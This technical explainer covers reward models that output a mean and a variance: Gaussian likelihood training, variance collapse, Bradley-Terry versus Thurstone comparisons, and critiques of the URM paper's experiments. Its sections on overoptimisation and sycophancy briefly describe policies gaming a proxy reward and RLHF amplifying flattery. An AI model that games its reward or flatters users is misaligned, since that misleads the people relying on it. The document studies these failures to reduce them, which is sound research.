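# Reward models that output a mean and a variance: training them, calibrating them and knowing when to trust them

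## What a reward model predicts, and what a variance adds

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict how a person would judge the response. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models because training towards better answers takes far more judgements than people can supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train the language model to imitate good examples. They then fit a reward model to a limited set of human judgements and train the language model further towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

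Most reward models output one number per response. Some output two, the mean and variance of a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The variance is meant to show where the mean is less reliable, but whether it does depends on the kind of error.

### Training on ratings and on comparisons

In most of these networks, a language model turns the text into a vector, and a small output layer, called the head, turns the vector into a score. The labels come in two main forms.

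With ratings, annotators grade each response separately. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 response pairs, three to five annotators per pair give each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Developers train the model to minimise the squared difference between its output and the ratings. For a response with ratings of 2, 3 and 4, the best output is the average, 3.

With pairwise comparisons, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. There is no target number any more, so something has to connect scores to choices. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

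P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picked B, it is 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores towards each other. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, and a Bradley-Terry score has no meaningful zero.

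### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, only more computation for every answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Left unchecked, this can drift towards odd text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, write the resulting training signal as

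r(x, y) − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training, π_ref the reference model and η the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take responses from π, work out the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under π than under π_ref, and average. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they separate. The optimum of this trade-off has a simple form: each response's original probability gets multiplied by e^(r/η) and then rescaled. With η = 0.5, a response that scores one point above another gains a factor of about 7 on it. An error of one point in the reward model gains exactly the same factor.

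Best-of-n sampling also has a KL divergence from the base policy, even though it involves no training. The standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16.

If either method is pushed far enough, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout an experiment would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. When they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later declined. For best-of-n, the curve fitted d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the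 KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. In their runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found the same shape in methods that train the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also considered the amount of data. In their analysis the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log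 M by a factor of only 1.4. The exact formula is less certain than the general trend, since a plain log M fits almost equally well for their smallest proxy. Their gold standard is also a model (70 billion parameters), and no humans took part. But the returns on data do look steeply diminishing, so collecting more labels may do little to fix overoptimisation.

Noise is one possible explanation for the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as the quality. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for lucky noise, so the real gain is half the apparent one. But as Gao and colleagues point out, true quality would still rise with the proxy score under this simple model, only more slowly. They saw it fall, so either the noise is more harmful than this model assumes or the proxy has other faults.

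### Three responses with the same score

Three responses can all receive a score of 3.0 on the five-point scale for different reasons. The first is mediocre, and five annotators rated it 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The second is divisive, with ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. The third is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output of 3.0 isn't based on ratings of similar responses. A developer would want to treat the three differently but can't tell them apart from the score alone.

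Comparisons don't remove the problem. A predicted preference of 50% could mean that every annotator is indifferent between A and B, or that half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better, beyond slight preferences, in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and about 39% of those in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Mostly they disagreed because they wanted different lengths or levels of technical detail, or read a vague prompt differently, not because they were careless. Yet a standard model trained on the averaged HelpSteer2 ratings scored sharply split pairs much more like agreed pairs than like ties. It predicted a gap of 1.34 points between the two responses when annotators were sharply split, compared with 1.57 when they agreed and 0.86 when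 most of them called the pair a tie.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to detect split pairs from the size of the predicted gap. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen split pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is guessing. The single-score models, including two large published ones, all had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on each annotator's label instead of the majority vote made no real difference. The mean-and-variance models that Zhang and colleagues designed reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

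### What the mean and the variance say about one response

The mean is the centre of the distribution. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root, which is in the same units as the ratings. The mediocre and divisive answers above both have a mean of 3, but the mediocre one has a variance of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.63, while the divisive one has a variance of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1.79. In a normal distribution, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so a model that had learned these numbers would predict that most ratings of the mediocre answer fall between 2.4 and 3.6, and most ratings of the divisive one between 1.2 and 4.8.

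A Gaussian head predicts a mean and a variance for any response, including ones that no annotator has rated. The version by Lou and colleagues outputs the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation, because taking the exponential of that logarithm ensures that the standard deviation is positive. Training can use a loss that decreases as the head assigns higher probability to the observed ratings.

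The bell shape is a simplification, and it fits the divisive answer rather poorly. It puts the most probability at 3, which only one annotator in five chose, and some on ratings below 1 and above 5. This might be part of why, on HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the probability of each of the five ratings was better at detecting splits than the mean-and-variance model (0.65 against 0.58).

When a response is unlike those in the training data, the predicted variance is as much an extrapolation as the predicted mean. The head learns how widely ratings spread on the kinds of response it was trained on, but nothing in that training forces the predicted variance to grow when the input is unfamiliar.

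### Label noise, limited data and systematic bias

Aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the labels themselves, such as disagreement between annotators, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training lets a model predict heads with better than 50% confidence. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right prediction that comes from limited data, so more data would reduce it.

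The divisive answer has five ratings with a standard deviation of 1.79. The standard error of the average (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings) is therefore 0.80, so the true average could easily be 2.5 or 3.5. With 500 ratings from the same population, the standard error would shrink to 0.08. The annotators would disagree as much as before, but there would be hardly any doubt about their average.

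Researchers therefore usually estimate the two kinds of uncertainty with different tools. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) pairs aleatoric uncertainty with Gaussian-output reward models and epistemic uncertainty with Bayesian reward models, which keep a probability distribution over the network's weights (a posterior) instead of one best setting. The more common tool for epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble, several models or heads trained separately. Their scores should be similar where data are plentiful and can differ where data are thin. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly tracks the spread across an ensemble separately from the spread across repeated human annotations.

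Systematic bias is an error that the labels share, so collecting more of them does not average it away. A familiar example is a bias towards longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports an estimate in which a language model following a length-preferring principle reproduced 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in PRISM, two collections of human preferences, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some of this may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be better, but a bias towards flattery is harder to defend. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the reward one would learn from the entire population's preferences, ignoring sampling noise and the network's limits. If raters favour responses that affirm their own stance, this idealised reward is also higher for agreement.

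A bias that all annotators share is hard to handle, and neither uncertainty estimate is meant to capture it. If every annotator adds half a point for length to an answer that deserves a 3, five hundred ratings will give a very precise estimate of the wrong score, 3.5. Methods that use uncertainty as a safeguard tend to need the error to be small when the uncertainty is small. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting*, for instance, assumes that the error in the reward is bounded by a function of the measured uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of epistemic uncertainty estimates in general, recommends treating them as lower bounds and assessing a model's bias separately, through held-out validation or expert knowledge. For a reward model, the held-out labels would have to come from another source, because labels from the same annotators would have the same bias.

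### Disagreement or ignorance

Anyone building a reward model that outputs a variance first has to decide what the variance should represent. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, describes the options as two assumptions about where the randomness is.

One approach assumes that each response has a single fixed reward and that chance enters only when an annotator makes a choice, through the Bradley-Terry probability. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward then reflects the model's lack of knowledge. *RewardUQ* uses this approach and calls it the more common one. A second approach, in which *RewardUQ* includes the model of Lou and colleagues, assumes that the reward itself varies and follows a Gaussian whose variance depends on the response. The variance then represents human disagreement, and it changes the predictions. With the earlier gap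 of 1 and a variance of 3.2 for each reward, the predicted preference for A, averaged over the possible rewards, drops from 73% to about 63%. It approaches 50% as the variance grows.

Disagreement and ignorance call for different training. To learn disagreement, a model needs the individual labels, preferably several for the same response, because a majority vote discards the disagreement. Estimating ignorance requires only one label per item, but it also requires several models or a posterior.

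Ignorance and disagreement also call for different responses. High ignorance is a reason to collect more labels, or to distrust a high score during optimisation. High disagreement might be a reason to ask the user what they want, or to stop treating one of two reasonable answers as the winner. Lou and colleagues, however, note that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, and argue that high uncertainty from either source makes a prediction unreliable, so it can be filtered out. That seems defensible for filtering, but it is not for deciding which responses to send back to annotators, because choosing them by a variance that measures disagreement would spend the budget on matters of taste, which more labels cannot settle.

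## Training the mean and the variance on rating scores

Ratings are the easier kind of label to start with because each one is a number on the same scale as the model's output. Training on them requires a head with two outputs per score, one for the mean and one for the variance, and a loss that trains both. The head is simple to build, but the loss needs more care because with one popular choice, the variance output carries no information about the spread of the ratings.

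### From the hidden state to two outputs

A reward model's head usually takes as input the last hidden state, which is the language model's final-layer vector at the end of the response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a linear layer with five outputs, one for each attribute its annotators rated: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

A Gaussian head has two outputs per attribute, so ten for HelpSteer2's five attributes. In the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) of Lou and colleagues, these are the mean μ and the logarithm of the standard deviation, s. Setting σ = e^s keeps σ positive and makes the variance e^(2s). The usual alternative to the exponential is softplus, log(1 + e^z), where z is the raw output. The two functions give similar values for negative outputs, but the exponential grows much faster for large positive ones. At z = 5, softplus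 gives about 5 and the exponential gives 148. Raising s by 1 multiplies URM's variance by 7.4, so an unusual input can easily produce an enormous variance.

### The Gaussian negative log-likelihood

The normal distribution assigns a rating y the probability density

p(y) = 1/√(2πσ²) · exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²))

Training should make the observed ratings probable, so the loss is the negative logarithm of this density:

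L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log 2π

The last term is constant and has no effect on training. The middle term is the squared error divided by the variance, so predicting a large variance makes errors cheap. The first term grows with the variance and stops the model from claiming a large variance everywhere. The gradients are

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

Gradient descent moves the predicted mean towards the rating. It raises the predicted variance when the squared error is larger than the current variance and lowers it when the squared error is smaller. Over many ratings, the two outputs settle at the average rating and the average squared error, which are the mean and variance of the ratings.

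When there are several attributes, Lou and colleagues add their losses together. This treats the attributes as independent once the response is known. They call this assumption fair, but it causes trouble later, when the attributes have to be combined into one reward.

### Four ratings that differ and four that agree

Suppose four annotators rate a response 2, 4, 4 and 2. The predicted mean settles at 3 and every squared error is 1, so the average loss, without the constant, is ½ log σ² + 1/(2σ²). The loss is 0.82 at a variance of 4, 0.50 at a variance of 1 and 1.31 at a variance of 0.25. The minimum is at 1, the variance of the four ratings.

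If all four annotators give a 3 and the model predicts a mean of 3, the squared error is zero and only log σ remains in the loss. This term is −2.3 at σ = 0.1 and −4.6 at σ = 0.01, and it has no lower limit. With URM's parameterisation, the gradient on s is exactly 1 however small σ gets, so training keeps shrinking σ, a problem called variance collapse.

Four identical ratings are far too little evidence for a variance near zero. Even if one annotator in five would give a different rating, four in a row would still agree 41% of the time. A variance near zero also makes training unstable, because the gradient on the mean is divided by σ². If a fifth annotator gives a 4, one point from the predicted mean, the gradient has size 1 when σ = 1 and size 10,000 when σ = 0.01.

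The squared error on the training data can also go to zero without unanimous ratings, because a large network can memorise a small dataset over several passes. Lou and colleagues train for a single pass over HelpSteer2, which limits memorisation.

The standard fix is to put a floor under the variance, for example σ² = σ²_min + softplus(z). For whole-number ratings, a reasonable starting value for the floor is 1/12, or about 0.083, because a rating of 3 can stand for any opinion between 2.5 and 3.5, and a uniform distribution over an interval of length one has that variance. With this floor, the unanimous response gets a standard deviation of 0.29 instead of zero, and the gradient from the fifth annotator's 4 drops from 10,000 to 12. A developer should still check the value on held-out ratings.

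### Why regression on sampled scores shrinks the variance

Lou and colleagues trained URM in a second way. The head outputs μ and σ, the program draws α from a standard normal distribution, and the score is r = μ + ασ. The loss is the squared difference between r and the label R. Writing the score this way (the reparameterisation trick) lets gradients reach both μ and σ.

It looks like a way to train a distribution, but averaging the loss over α gives

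E[(μ + ασ − R)²] = (μ − R)² + σ²

because α has mean 0 and variance 1, so the cross term disappears. The variance enters only as a cost. For the ratings 2, 4, 4 and 2 the expected loss at the best mean is 1 + σ², and for 3, 3, 3 and 3 it is σ². In both cases the best variance is zero and the gradient on s is 2σ². Nothing about how far the annotators disagreed reaches the second output.

Lou and colleagues derive the same result in their appendix. In practice, they saw the trained value fall to around 0.01, while the likelihood-trained head kept a reasonable variance for every attribute. The value doesn't reach zero in a finite run because the gradient shrinks along with σ². They suggest that the remaining value indicates how familiar the model is with an input. That could be true, since training has had more chances to shrink σ on inputs like the training data, but it would be a by-product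 of how long training ran, and the value doesn't estimate the variance of anything. They use the likelihood-trained version for their uncertainty experiments.

The released checkpoint, *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* on Hugging Face, was trained by sampled regression, according to its model card. Its score may still be good, but its second output should not be read as a spread of human ratings.

### Badly fitted examples lose influence

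The likelihood loss can also slow learning on the responses whose ratings the network predicts poorly. The gradient on the mean is the error divided by the variance. If the predicted means for two responses are both one point off, and the predicted standard deviations are 0.5 and 2, the gradients are 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16. The smaller gradient is appropriate if the second response's ratings are noisy. But the network may not have learned to predict their mean yet. In that case, its large errors raise the predicted variance, which shrinks the gradient on the mean and slows learning further.

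Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed how severe this problem can be in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to fit a sine wave with almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). With squared error, the network found the best fit in about 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian likelihood it still fitted poorly after 10 million. Changing the optimiser or the architecture didn't help. Under the likelihood loss, the network first learned roughly a straight line and set the variance to match the errors. It then improved on part of the curve and got stuck on the rest, where the weighting had the same effect as sampling the points about a hundred times less often. In a second dataset, on predicting how objects move, the likelihood loss ignored the most important points, those where something non-trivial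 happened.

Their remedy, called β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β). The factor comes from the current prediction, and the program treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. The gradient on the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2−2β)

With β = 0, this is the ordinary likelihood. With β = 1, the mean is trained exactly as it would be under squared error, while the variance is still fitted to the errors. Setting β = 0.5 divides by σ instead of σ², which reduces the ratio of 16 in the example above to 4. Seitzer and colleagues found that 0.5 generally gave the best compromise between an accurate mean and a good likelihood. They advise monitoring the ordinary likelihood, because the weighted loss no longer measures how good the model is.

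None of their experiments used a reward model. Reward models plausibly have the same problem, because a response with one subtle factual error is hard for the model to score even if every annotator who checks it gives the same low rating. An easy test is to train a plain squared-error head on the same data and compare how accurately the two heads' means predict held-out ratings. If the Gaussian head does clearly worse, β = 0.5 is worth trying.

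### What HelpSteer2's labels leave for the variance

Most of the annotators' disagreement is removed from HelpSteer2, the dataset used to train URM, before training starts. Everything so far has assumed that the training labels still contain it.

Wang and colleagues collected three ratings per response and recruited two more annotators when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. They kept only the three ratings that agreed most. If even those differed by more than two points for either response in a pair, they dropped the pair, which removed about 10% of the data and left 10,681 pairs. Together with the vendor's quality control, this filtering discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.791 in the final data.

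The released labels are averages over the ratings that were kept. In slides about the dataset, Wang and colleagues give the example of five ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. (The released scores run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, which changes the mean but not the variance.) The mean of all five is 0.8, but they regard the 4 as noise, so the label becomes 0. The five ratings have a variance of 2.56, but the reward model is trained only on the 0.

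The divisive answer from the previous section had ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. The rule keeps the three that agree most, which are either 1, 1 and 3 or 3, 5 and 5, and both sets pass the two-point filter. The label is therefore 1.67 or 4.33 depending on how the tie is broken, so an answer that split its annotators evenly around 3 goes into training as clearly bad or clearly good.

This cleaning is easy to justify for training a mean. A 340-billion-parameter model trained on the result ranked first in June 2024 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. But the cleaning removes the disagreement between raters needed to train a variance, because ratings of 2, 4, 4 and 2 produce the same label as ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 3.

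When a head is trained on one averaged label per response, its variance converges to the mean squared gap between the prediction and the label among responses with similar representations in the network. That gap includes differences in quality that the network doesn't capture, plus whatever noise is left in the average. Even a plain average of three independent ratings has only a third of the variance of a single rating. So the output is best read as an estimate of how far the prediction is likely to be from the averaged label. It is useful for filtering out bad predictions, but it is far too low as a measure of how much raters disagree.

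Helpfulness labels in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 1.27 across the whole dataset, so a head that ignored its input would output a standard deviation of 1.27 for every response. A useful head should usually output a lower value on ordinary text.

When Wang and colleagues needed a probability distribution over scores, they used a Beta distribution matched to the training data. Its width depends only on the predicted score, rather than being predicted separately for each response. In the middle of the scale, the standard deviation is about 0.4 points.

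A developer who wants the variance to measure disagreement should instead use each annotator's rating as a separate training example.

### Combining the attributes into one reward

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning need a single reward, usually a weighted sum of the attribute scores. For some of their training runs, Wang and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence and left out complexity and verbosity. If the errors in the attribute scores are independent, the variance of a weighted sum is

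Var(Σ wᵢ rᵢ) = Σ wᵢ² σᵢ²

URM instead adds up the variances without weights. Suppose response A has a variance of 0.2 each for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 1 each for complexity and verbosity. Response B has 0.8 each for helpfulness and correctness, and 0.2 each for the other three. The plain sums are 2.6 for A and 2.2 for B, so a filter based on them would discard A first. With the weights above, the variance of the actual reward is 0.25 for A and 0.89 for B. The plain sum gets the order wrong because most of A's uncertainty is about attributes that don't affect the reward.

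Independence is also doubtful. Across HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943. Most of that could be because good responses are good in both respects, which the two means already capture. Only correlation between the errors left after subtracting the means affects the variance, and those errors are probably correlated because the same annotators gave both ratings. Correlated errors add 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂ to the variance for each pair of attributes, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ were as high as 0.943 for helpfulness and correctness, the variance for response B would rise from 0.89 to about 1.68.

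A developer can estimate ρ from the errors on held-out data. If the weights are fixed in advance, it's simpler to compute each annotator's weighted score and train one Gaussian head on those scores, because their spread already reflects the correlations.

### How URM scored on RewardBench

Lou and colleagues released URM in 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. They took two existing 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork (built on Llama 3.1) and FsfairX (built on Llama 3), replaced the head of each, and trained the whole network on HelpSteer2. The table lists RewardBench scores, which are average accuracies over four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning).

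| Head and training | Skywork base | FsfairX base |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Single scores, no variance | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
| Gaussian head, sampled regression | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |
| Gaussian head, likelihood | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 87.6 ± 0.4 |

With the FsfairX base, training an ordinary head on HelpSteer2 accounts for 3.9 of the 5.5 points gained, and sampled regression adds the other 1.6. Of the two Gaussian versions, only the likelihood-trained head has a meaningful variance, and it is slightly worse than the ordinary head on both bases. This would fit the problem that Seitzer and colleagues describe, though the gaps are small and Lou and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They expect likelihood training to do better on messier data than HelpSteer2, but they didn't test that either.

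They think sampled regression works well because the random noise makes the model more robust. But according to their appendix, the sampled-regression model averages the weights of two separately trained models, while the likelihood model is a single one. They report that averaging helped sampled regression a lot and made the likelihood model worse. So the 1.2-point gap between the two on the Skywork base partly reflects the averaging.

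The 92.9 may also be inflated by overlap between training and test data. On the Skywork base, URM combines its attributes with a gating layer, a small network that chooses the weights for each input. Lou and colleagues trained this layer on a Skywork preference dataset that turned out to overlap with RewardBench's test questions. They report that URM performs about as well without the gating layer. The four category scores they give for that version average 92.6, down from 92.9, with most of the loss in hard chat (88.2 to 86.4). That average is practically level with the original model's 92.5. Sampling error on the benchmark's 2,985 questions is about half a point, though it matters less when two models answer the same questions. Skywork also made the base model, so removing the gating layer may not remove all of the overlap.

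The FsfairX version has no gating layer, so its result is clearer evidence that the recipe produces a good scorer. Neither result is much evidence about the variance, because RewardBench only tests which of two responses gets the higher score.

### Whether URM's variance detects bad predictions

Lou and colleagues tested the variance directly by comparing familiar inputs from HelpSteer2 with unfamiliar multiplication questions. They chose multiplication because language models are known to be poor at it and randomly generated numbers are unlikely to be in the training data. The predicted variances were much larger on the multiplication questions.

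The appendix lists three multiplication questions, such as 233 × 6124, all with the correct answer. This test is weak because the familiar and unfamiliar examples differ in several ways. The familiar ones come from URM's own training set, and Lou and colleagues picked ones with consistent scores, which should have low variance anyway. They are also conversations in ordinary prose, while the unfamiliar ones contain only an arithmetic question and a number. Any of these differences could explain the difference in variance. A more convincing test would compare new prompts from the same source as HelpSteer2 with several kinds of unfamiliar but normal-looking text.

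A second experiment is more persuasive. On 2,000 held-out prompts, they removed every pair in which either response had a summed variance above a threshold, and accuracy on the remaining pairs was higher when the threshold was stricter. The variance therefore seems to carry some information about errors on ordinary data. It is less clear how much it adds, because with a plain reward model one can also remove doubtful pairs by dropping those whose two scores are close.

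Lou and colleagues then used the variance to select training pairs for a language model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model learns directly from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. They used the iterative version, which alternates between generating new responses and training on them. In each round, the language model answered 8,000 prompts several times, and URM ranked the answers to make the pairs. Training on all the pairs gave poor results and even made the language model worse. Training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty produced a model that beat one trained with the software's recommended reward model, which closely matches the starting language model. The improvement is large, but they describe no run that discards half of the pairs at random or keeps the half with the largest score gaps, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes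 from the variance.

The last experiment used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and penalised responses whose uncertainty was above a threshold. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. Without a penalty, the trained model won 60.2% of comparisons against the model it started from. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all did better, and 50 did best. Lou and colleagues explain that the lower thresholds leave too few acceptable responses to learn from.

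Those thresholds are oddly high. Scores between 0 and 4 can't have a variance above 4, so the variances of five attributes can't add up to more than 20. Across HelpSteer2, they add up to only about 4.7. Lou and colleagues don't mention rescaling the scores. If they didn't rescale them, all three thresholds were above the total variance of the entire dataset, and two were above anything real ratings could produce. For the threshold of 50 to have had any effect, the predicted total variance must have exceeded 50 for some responses. Such values can only be extrapolation, which an exponential output makes easy. The penalty may still have worked as a crude detector of strange text, but it wasn't responding to disagreement between annotators.

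Lou and colleagues also built an ensemble version, URME, to measure uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned. The ensemble is better suited to detecting unusual text.

### Comparisons with other methods

There is little independent evidence on how Gaussian heads trained on ratings compare with the alternatives. *RewardUQ* benchmarks only ensembles and Bayesian methods.

The closest comparison is *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which predicts quantiles instead of a Gaussian. A 90% quantile is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The model learns it with the pinball loss, which is 0.9 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per point when it is too high, so the average loss is lowest at the 90% quantile. Predicting several quantiles lets the distribution be lopsided, which a Gaussian can't be. The median serves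 as the reward, and the width of an interval between two quantiles serves as the uncertainty. Pan and colleagues then adjust the interval on held-out data so that it covers 90% of ratings.

On HelpSteer, they measured the mean squared error on the half of the test set where each method was most confident. Their method reached 0.387, compared with 0.396 for the next best, 0.433 for an ensemble and 0.611 for a model with no uncertainty estimate, which was scored on a random half. Each method's predictions are scored on its own half, so a lower error could come from better predictions, better uncertainty estimates or an easier half. Their results table does not include a plain Gaussian head. In the abstract, they claim less reward hacking and better alignment, but their reported experiments only cover prediction on fixed datasets, and they leave most of the testing in reinforcement learning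 to future work.

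## Training the mean and the variance on pairwise comparisons

Much preference data consists of pairwise comparisons, which provide no squared error for learning a variance. A developer can still train both the mean and the variance, because people's choices are less predictable when opinions about a response vary widely. But comparisons carry less information than ratings, and the size of a variance learned from them is partly arbitrary.

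### From two Gaussians to a preference probability

Suppose an annotator's opinion of response A is a draw from a normal distribution with mean r_A and standard deviation s_A. The opinion of response B is an independent draw with mean r_B and standard deviation s_B, and the annotator picks whichever draw is higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean r_A − r_B and variance s_A² + s_B². The probability that it is positive is

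P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. With means of 1 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.5, the variances add up to 1.69 and the denominator is 1.3. The result is Φ(0.385), or about 65%.

The formula comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as how excellent a specimen looks to a judge. He assumed that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, and he called the spread of these impressions the discriminal dispersion. He also allowed for a correlation ρ between the impressions of A and B, which makes the variance of their difference s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B.

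Gaussian reward models usually set the correlation ρ between the two responses' rewards to zero, which is questionable because a strict annotator thinks less of both responses. This strictness cancels out in the comparison. If both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is 0.5, the difference has a variance of 1 instead of 2. With the same means, a model that assumes no correlation can only match the annotators' choices by predicting a variance of 0.5 for each response. So a variance learned from comparisons leaves out disagreement about how generous to be, while one learned from ratings would include it.

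In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone noted that every judgment contains at least two dispersions, so one can measure a single dispersion only indirectly. Later, in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, he compared a version of his law of comparative judgment that allows unequal dispersions with a simpler one that assumes they are all equal, and described a criterion for choosing between them. Developers of reward models face a similar choice, because the Bradley-Terry model is close to the simpler version.

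### What Bradley-Terry cannot express

The same reasoning gives the Bradley-Terry formula if each opinion is a fixed reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, with the same width for every response. Because the width is fixed, the model can only represent disagreement by moving the two rewards closer together.

A Bradley-Terry model can fit a single pair with one reward per response. If 65% of annotators prefer A, a reward gap of 0.62 gives that percentage. But the model can't always fit the data when a divisive response appears in several comparisons. Suppose one answer is clearly poor (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5), one is clearly good (mean 3, standard deviation 0.5), and a third divides opinion (mean 1.5, standard deviation 3). Under the Gaussian formula, the good answer beats the divisive one 69% of the time, the divisive one beats the poor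 one 69% of the time, and the good one beats the poor one almost always. No three Bradley-Terry rewards fit all three percentages, because each 69% requires a gap of 0.8. That puts the good answer 1.6 above the poor one, so the model predicts that it wins only 83% of the time.

Two pairs can also have the same preference percentage but different gaps in quality. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone described three specimens, each with a dispersion 1.5 times that of the one before. If the second is 1 point better than the first and the third is 1.5 points better than the second, 71% of judges prefer the better specimen in each pair.

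Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observed the shrinking gaps in practice in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority votes and another on soft labels, which are the fractions of annotators who preferred each response. The soft-label model had smaller gaps between rewards.

### How a choice changes the predicted variance

Let d be the gap r_A − r_B, S the denominator √(s_A² + s_B²), and z = d/S. If the annotator picks A, the loss is −log Φ(z), and its gradient on S is

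∂L/∂S = (φ(z) / Φ(z)) · d / S²

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Everything here is positive except possibly d. If the choice agrees with the predicted means, d is positive and training shrinks S. If the annotator picks the response with the lower mean, training increases S. When the two means are equal, the variances get no gradient at all.

Over many judgments of one pair, these pushes balance when Φ(d/S) equals the fraction of annotators who picked A. If everyone picked A, the pushes never balance, and the loss keeps falling as d grows or S shrinks. This is the comparison version of the variance collapse that unanimous ratings cause. Majority voting makes it more common because it turns a 3–2 split into a label that looks unanimous. A developer should therefore train on the individual votes or on soft labels, which give the same average loss for a given pair.

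The Gaussian loss also penalizes mistaken clicks more heavily than the Bradley-Terry loss does. If the model predicts A with z = 4 and the annotator clicks B by mistake, the loss is 10.4. A Bradley-Terry model with a similarly confident gap of 6.8 has a loss of 6.8. The mistake also pushes up the predicted variance of both responses, so it helps to check the pairs with the highest losses for labelling errors before interpreting a large variance as real disagreement.

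### Hidden context in the labels

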